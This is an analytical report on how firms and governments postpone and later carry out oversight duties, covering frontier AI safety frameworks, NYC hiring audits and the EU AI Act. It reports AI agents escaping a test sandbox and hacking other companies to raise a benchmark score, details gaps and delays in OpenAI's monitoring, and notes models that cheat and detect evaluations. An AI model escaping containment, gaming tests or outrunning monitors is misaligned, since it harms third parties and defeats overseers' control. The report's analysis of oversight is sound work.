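The five cases closest to completion all involved checks that people already knew how to do. But a known method does not guarantee quick work, since Monzo and Microsoft were both slow to adopt methods their competitors already used.

The table has no good example of people having to invent a check after deployment. In Myanmar, much of Facebook's trouble came from having too few reviewers who could read Burmese. The Dronology team's unsolved problem with handing control of a drone to a human is a clearer case, though a small one.

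### Exempting what is already in use

Amazon's safer default left old storage buckets as they were, and environmental law often treats old factories and cars the same way. Economists call a complete exemption for existing things *grandfathering*. Some of these exemptions last for decades. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) estimates the effects of exemptions under the US Clean Air Act that date from the 1970s.

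Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reviewed the research on rules that are stricter for new plants and products than for old ones. Stavins thinks politics explains much of their popularity. Existing companies benefit when new competitors face higher costs, and legislators can place the burden on factories that don't exist yet and so have no workers or owners to complain. There are also reasonable arguments for these rules, since fitting pollution controls to a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one, and it can seem unfair to change the rules for someone who has already built.

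A stricter rule for new equipment gives people a reason to keep old equipment longer. Stavins describes research on the tighter emission standards for new American cars from 1981. The standards reduced sales of new cars by 2 to 5 per cent over five years, so more old cars stayed on the road. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 per cent higher over the first four years than they would otherwise have been, but 4.5 per cent lower by 1990.

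The wait can be much longer for power plants, which last for decades. One study in the review found that environmental regulation increased the age of US power plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983, though it mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Owners could lose an exemption by making a major modification that increased emissions. Because the line between maintenance and modification was unclear, some had a reason to avoid even useful improvements.

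Amazon's exemption probably does not have this side effect. The safer setting does not make a new bucket more expensive, so customers have little reason to keep an old one for its exemption. But old buckets do not wear out as cars do, so one that is open by mistake can stay open until somebody notices.

Stavins prefers rules that give owners of old and new plants the same reason to cut pollution, such as a limit on total emissions with tradable permits.

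### What disasters change

Microsoft launched its repair programme after the theft of government emails, and Facebook hired most of its Burmese-speaking reviewers after the attacks on the Rohingya. Disasters can prompt work, but not always the right work. Congress passed the 1962 drug law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. The harm concerned safety, but the law also required proof that drugs worked, which created the backlog of old drugs.

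Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) describes five ways governments respond to a disaster. They may change policy without investigating, publish a superficial report, or make changes that have little to do with what investigators recommended. Birkland calls the reports produced in these three cases "fantasy learning documents". Governments may also investigate carefully and then do nothing, or investigate carefully and act on what they find, as NASA did when it began inspecting heat shields much more closely after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

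Disaster relief also tends to crowd out prevention. According to Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster*, the US government's main programme for reducing damage from future disasters received less than 2 per cent as much money as disaster relief between 1988 and mid-1996. A later study found that every dollar spent on prevention brought four dollars in benefits. Rebuilding is the best time to make a town safer, but by then local people mainly want to get back to normal.

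Even useful work may not survive once attention moves on. In 1997 the federal emergency agency created Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. Supporters gave it some credit for the relatively light damage in Seattle from a 2001 earthquake. The Bush administration ended the programme that year, calling it ineffective, though it was too new for firm evidence either way. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because the agency's director had created it and Congress had not required it. The Cyber Safety Review Board was vulnerable for the same reason, since a president had created it by executive order.

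### The limits of a dozen cases

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. The pesticide programme, for example, had a count, deadlines, a known method and an order covering every existing limit, so nobody can tell from that case how it would have gone without the deadlines.

The way cases come to light can also create a false pattern. Suppose companies postpone 1,000 checks, of which agencies count 500, and eventually finish 70 per cent of both the counted and the uncounted checks. Agencies publish the results for the counted checks. An uncounted check becomes public only when a regulator catches a company that left it undone, which happens 15 times. A researcher would find that companies finished 70 per cent of the counted checks and none of the 15 uncounted ones on record, so counting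 would look decisive even though it made no difference.

The table has a similar problem, because several of its counted cases come from agencies that had to publish their progress, while most of the company cases come from enforcement notices and investigations. A company that quietly caught up would probably appear in neither. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) argues that settlements without prosecution do not work because companies have broken the law again after signing them. Those cases prove that settlements can fail, but to estimate how often they fail, we would also need to count the companies that signed one and did not break the law again.

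Some conclusions hold regardless of how the cases came to light. A single well-documented failure can show that a condition is not always enough. A count was not enough for the industrial chemicals, nor was a deadline for the old drugs. Facebook's outside assessor did not prevent its privacy failures, and the violence in Myanmar did not lead the company to clear the old posts. Neither an outside deadline nor a disaster seems essential, since Coinbase Europe appears to have finished without either.

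Other conclusions rest on research without the table's selection problem. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to think that auditors report more honestly when the company under review neither chooses nor pays them. The evidence that companies relapse after a monitor leaves is weaker, because nobody assigned monitors at random, but it held up under several tests. The car and power-plant studies support the view that stricter rules for new equipment can keep old equipment in use for longer. None of this research compares the seven conditions with one another. Researchers have done little to test whether a complete halt to growth would get the work done faster.

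## What have frontier AI developers put off, and what have they since delivered?

Between 2023 and 2025, most oversight obligations on frontier AI developers came from their own promises. As with Facebook's moderation, a developer that fell behind could do the work late or change the promise. Developers have done both, and the two are easy to confuse because companies usually announce a weaker promise as an update to their safety policy.

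### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, and to publish reports on what the models could do. They also promised to protect the *weights* of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House said the companies would start immediately, so the commitments had no later deadline.

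The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence on each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the items. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. Apple satisfied four, but had only had five months to comply.

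Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk the commitments listed. They were also the only two with agreements giving a US government institute direct access to their models.

A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, but it may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards against theft. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but eight of them made no models that produce either. Every company satisfied the item on reporting what its models can do, which also helps to promote them. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter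 of their judgements, largely because the commitments were vague.

### Safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 of the 20 as having published one by December 2025. METR had already counted 12 in March 2025, so the companies that missed the deadline made no visible progress over the next nine months. One of the 12, Elon Musk's company xAI, had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took six.

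Under the Seoul commitments, each company's framework was also supposed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below them. By METR's tally, nine of the 12 frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. So fewer than a third of the 20 companies had published everything they promised. METR's comparison of the texts does not show whether the companies follow their frameworks.

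### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

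The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that safety work elsewhere in the company will make up the total. It never clearly explained how to calculate the 20 per cent, which makes the promise almost impossible for an outsider to check.

The promise has also become much easier to keep. By OpenAI's own figures, its computing power grew about 9.5 times between 2023 and 2025. If the promise meant a fifth of what the company was running in 2023, that was only about 2 per cent of what it was running two years later. A fixed amount becomes a smaller share of computing power as the company grows, while the systems it was meant to make safe become more capable.

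### Shorter tests and late reports

Developers promised to test their models before release but did not say for how long. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one said they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a much more capable model.

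OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten a test, but it helps less in finding dangers that nobody has thought to look for, and the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that finding them can take a long time.

Outside testers made similar complaints in July 2026, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some said they now had days instead of weeks for testing. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits prevented large or thorough tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because the companies give access voluntarily. The article includes no response from a developer about testing time.

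Both reports rely heavily on unnamed testers, who naturally want more time and better access, and neither gives an industry average. But the reports are 15 months apart and describe the same trend. Meanwhile, the models have become harder to test. Chan also told Axios that they increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is evaluating them.

Some safety reports also came out after the products they covered. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February 2025 and published the safety report on 25 February, when it extended access to other customers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, in what it said was an experimental first release, and published a short report about three weeks later. xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier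 model. OpenAI's version of the White House commitments supports that answer, since it covered only models more powerful than any already available.

These delays are far shorter than Monzo's seven years. But companies now replace their models every few months, so a report that is six weeks late is unavailable for much of the time when it would have been most useful.

### How the frameworks changed

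Anthropic published the first framework of the Seoul type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in roughly the same way. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold must have stronger safeguards before the company releases it or, in some cases, continues to develop it.

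The developers have met some important obligations under these frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections with its model Claude Opus 4, including filters that block help with weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. It introduced them as a precaution, before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold that required them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the company's policy, counts these protections as a success. Google DeepMind had given itself until early 2025 to put its framework into practice, and in February 2025 it said it had applied the framework to Gemini 2.0.

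In September 2026 OpenAI decided that a new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it was the company's first model at that level and needed stronger safeguards. To save money, a company might have argued that Astra fell just short of that level.

Developers weakened other obligations, sometimes before they had to meet them:

| Developer and date | Earlier version | Later version | Developer's explanation |
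|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test for dangerous abilities every three months | Every six months | Avoids rushed, lower-quality tests |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Aim to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training | Test regularly, with no fixed interval | Experience with the framework and advice from experts |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release if the risk is above "medium" after safeguards | Release of "high" capability models if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Clearer guidance and stronger requirements for safeguards |
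| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test before release for the ability to manipulate people | Rely on terms of service and monitoring after release | Focus on the most important risks |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers sophisticated insiders, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | Excludes all sophisticated insiders | Described as a minor revision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No such commitment | Anthropic would fall behind less careful rivals |
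| Anthropic, February 2026 | Protect the weights of more advanced models from thieves backed by a state | A recommendation for the whole industry | Makes sense only if rivals do the same |

The first change in the table followed a missed deadline. Anthropic completed a round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to get better results out of the model. It disclosed this voluntarily and then doubled the interval between tests. A three-day delay hardly matters, and a rushed test can miss a danger, but under the new rule the company could test almost three months later than before and still be on time.

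OpenAI's higher ceiling is less drastic than it looks, because the old ceiling applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and the new version also judges a model by how well its safeguards work. The new version's exception for competition is more worrying. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasised a sharper focus on specific risks and did not present the changes as a retreat.

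Several changes came just as the old commitments were about to become burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard. On 10 February 2026, it said it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to develop a case identifying the most immediate risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had addressed them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic had at least published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, as it had promised.

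A company may discover that a rule is badly designed only when it has to apply it, so this timing does not prove bad faith. Revisions can also add obligations. In September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped testing for that risk before release.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic, which had set the pattern for the other developers, rewrote its policy in 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is close to the race model, in which a team that takes more care than its rivals is more likely to lose. Anthropic also said the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed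 a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same threshold. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding. They were unhappy about the rewrite at first, but came to prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

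In exchange, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and, in some cases, on those it uses only internally. It also published a list of safety goals with target dates. It kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival with better safeguards, if the cost was similar. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals, both useful first steps but not finished safeguards. It had launched some ambitious research projects and written an internal report on how keeping different data could improve its safeguards.

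Anthropic sets these goals and judges its own progress, much as Microsoft does with its security programme. An outside reviewer checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but is required to review a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request more outside reviews.

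Judged in the same way as the other industries, Anthropic later met in full the ASL-3 obligation as it stood when Claude Opus 4 came out. It cancelled the pause commitment, the stronger security standard and the written case for automated research. It no longer has to do that work, though it may eventually do some of it.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and reached the internet. The agents had then broken into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

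OpenAI had a monitoring system that might have caught them, but it was not running on the model that escaped. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Such misjudgments are a common problem with checking the riskiest cases first, because someone has to judge the risk before doing the check.

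After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed each type of work to resume only after deciding it was safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold without giving a start date. On 18 August, much of the research involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems.

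The new monitoring software examines a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot determine within another 30 minutes whether the alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the work. A fast-moving agent could therefore keep acting for up to an hour, and perhaps longer if the software is slow to detect a problem. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, which may help explain why OpenAI had not applied it everywhere before.

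In August OpenAI required this monitoring for training and tests of its stronger models that involved tools, and for every use of Astra with tools. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI therefore closed this gap about four months after disclosing the breach, much faster than Coinbase or Monzo closed theirs.

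One likely reason is that OpenAI made its own researchers wait for the new controls. This halt was only partial, and none of the earlier cases involved a complete one, but it fits the idea that people finish a check faster when they cannot carry on without it. Other explanations are possible: the breach was embarrassing and attracted a lot of attention, OpenAI already knew how to monitor its models, and it could add monitoring to future runs without going back through millions of old ones. OpenAI itself is the source for what it has fixed.

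The pause did not delay OpenAI's products for long. The company released Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the slowdown. At the time, it still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that this was "the big issue" and that other companies had the same gap (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

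### Calls for a slower pace

By early September, developers had temporarily changed their pace of work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. But he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions", and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

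Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that month, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. This is a change from February, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because slowing down alone would do little good.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. No particular incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude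 model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety work.

Anthropic's policy no longer required it to pause, so the company did more here than it had to. It was also returning to a weakness across the industry. Wang and colleagues had found that companies scored lower on protecting model weights than on any other White House commitment. Anthropic had one of the best scores on it, but still met only two of the three items.

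Amodei also said that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved. This comes closer than anything in the banking or cloud cases to making growth depend on finishing a check. But Anthropic chose the condition and will decide when it has been met, and existing Claude models remain on sale. If Anthropic adds the better filters only to new models, it will repeat Amazon's approach to storage buckets, though adding a filter to an old model should be much easier than changing a customer's settings.

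As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has also started working with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. This could solve some of the problems that testers described to Axios, because evaluators who are always there are not limited to the few days before each launch. It is too soon to know what they will find or how much of it they will be free to publish.

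### How much time the delay buys

Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can make up most of the lost time.

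Amodei and the forecasters are partly measuring different things. Six weeks is a long time to fall behind a rival, and it may be enough to fix a known security weakness before there is a valuable new model to steal. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much that research continues elsewhere in the company. But if nobody yet knows how to make a much more capable system safe, the useful measure is how much extra time people have to find out, and two or three days is almost nothing.

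Waiting periods appear to do more, since they slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development:

| Waiting period before a new model can be used in AI research | Estimate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland: full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence | 37 days |
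| 60 days | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | Lifland: full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 days | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did, so its results are not independent support for Lifland's. The estimates assume that developers keep observing the waiting period for a long time, whereas Anthropic has called its 14 days an experiment. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement.

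### Limits for every developer

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 people have signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories say each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

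OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on a series of limits on AI capability, with safeguards required before moving past each one (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki had suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. He expects major new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would stop when their models' scores fell to an agreed level, and continue only after reaching a specific milestone, such as a better way to monitor models' reasoning.

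Such a limit would have some of the features that seemed to help elsewhere. It would cover every developer that signed, allow further growth only after a check was finished, and give outsiders a number to track. Someone would still have to verify the number and decide whether a developer had reached the milestone.

The number is also hard to compare between models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 91 units. If one divides the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 130, the first scores 0.91 per piece and the second scores 0.70. The second has to stop, although it is no more capable. Measuring the error per letter instead of per piece would fix this particular problem.

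## Have governments made AI systems already in use meet later rules?

Whether a new law covers AI systems already in use often depends on whether it regulates use or sales. A law that regulates use applies to an older system the next time somebody uses it, while a law that regulates sales usually doesn't cover older systems unless legislators set a date by which they must comply. New York City, Colorado and the US federal government have mostly regulated use, and the European Union has mostly regulated sales.

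### Hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law makes no exception for tools that employers had already used for years.

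The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can comply by publishing the result and notifying applicants, although other discrimination laws still apply.

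For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

The other 95 per cent may not have been breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, and outsiders cannot see how much weight a hiring manager gives a score. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have one that falls outside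 the definition, or may be ignoring the law. Researchers can therefore count the employers that complied, but they cannot tell how many were required to. When the study's organisers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city.

Several auditors told interviewers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts all year. Employers withholding bad results may be why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, even though auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level.

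Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of it may fall outside the law. The audits were also weak tests of bias. Many lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, and once the researchers allowed for those gaps, tools that appeared to meet the 0.8 standard could often have failed it. Employers and auditors sometimes replaced the previous year's audit with a new one, and the city does not appear to keep a public collection, so old results can disappear.

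The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has mostly waited for complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. As with Coinbase's alerts, repeating the review exposed its faults. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

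The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a research division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The added staff can review published audits more carefully. But the department can't find the employers that wrongly published nothing without learning how they use their software.

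### US government agencies

The federal government's task was easier in one respect because it was regulating its own use of AI and could order its agencies to list their systems. In March 2024 the White House budget office gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it. Agencies could request extensions of up to a year.

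The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025, before the longest extensions could run out. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) urges agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps many of the safeguards. It covers both existing and new systems, and agencies must stop using any "high-impact" system whose risks they cannot properly reduce. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies had 365 days to document compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers. The new deadline, 3 April 2026, came 16 months after the original one.

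The safeguards include testing before deployment, an assessment of the system's likely impact, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way for people to appeal. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. These were some of the results in the weeks after the deadline:

| Result | Agencies and number of high-impact systems |
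|---|---|
| Reported that the safeguards were in place | Veterans Affairs (90), Labor (1) |
| Retired systems or moved them back to an earlier stage | Veterans Affairs (4), State (1) |
| Decided that systems were not high-impact after all | Energy (2), Environmental Protection Agency (1) |
| Still had safeguards missing or unfinished | State (2), NASA (1), Environmental Protection Agency (1) |
| Published no updated list and did not reply | Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services |

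Veterans Affairs has the most impressive record, having filled in all nine entries on safeguards for each of its 90 systems, some of which help to review colonoscopies and breast examinations. But the department made those entries itself, and they do not show how well the work was done. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its published list showed that monitoring procedures were unfinished and nobody had completed an independent review.

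The threat of having to stop using a system seems to have had some effect. Labor said it had paused or discontinued every system that fell short, and NASA said it had removed those that did not meet the requirements. An agency can also escape the requirements by reclassifying a system as not high-impact, as the Energy Department did with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That may have been the right decision, because people use Copilot for much routine office work. But reclassifying a system improves an agency's completion rate just as finishing the safeguards would, so readers of the lists need to know how many systems left the high-impact category and why.

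Agencies may waive a safeguard that would seriously obstruct critical work, but they have rarely used waivers. The Energy Department waived an independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had not classified the tool as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common.

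The missing updates matter more. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph a person and search for a match in a biometric database. A budget dispute had partially shut down the department for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. They had also been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

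### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 but never applied it. The law covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care, and required impact assessments and risk-management programmes. It was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes as a lighter regime.

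Colorado's new law does not require impact assessments or risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, but it does require some disclosure. For example, an employer that turns someone down with the help of a covered tool has 30 days to describe the tool's role in the decision. CFO Dive reports that the law applies to every decision made from 1 January 2027, so having bought a tool years earlier does not exempt a company. Colorado cancelled the main checks on the tools before any company had to carry them out, but it will make companies tell people more about how old and new tools affect them.

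### Europe's exemption for older systems

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties scheduled to start in stages. Some of the most demanding apply to "high-risk" systems, which include stand-alone software used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

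The original Act, as it appears on SpringLex, required a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 August 2026 to comply only if its design later changed significantly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties and widened this exemption. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. The table gives the main dates. Those for older systems come from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text.

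| Rule | Original start | Current start | Systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Models released before the start must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Systems released before the start had until 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
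| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | As for other high-risk systems | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 | No exemption |

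AI components of certain large EU databases have a separate deadline at the end of 2030.

The postponement also extended the exemption for systems already on the market to more systems. Suppose a company launched a stand-alone hiring tool in October 2026. Under the original Act, the tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first day. The amended Act delays those requirements by 16 months, to December 2027. Because the tool predates the new start date, the company can go on selling it to private employers indefinitely without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For AI in regulated products, the duties start one year later than planned, but the cut-off for the exemption appears to have moved by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028.

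The Omnibus also makes clear that the exemption covers a type and model of system. If a company lawfully sold even one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling identical units afterwards. A clinic could buy a new scanner in 2032 with AI that had never met the Act's high-risk requirements, although the scanner would still have to satisfy medical device law. Amazon's exemption for old storage buckets was narrower, because every bucket created after the change got the safer setting.

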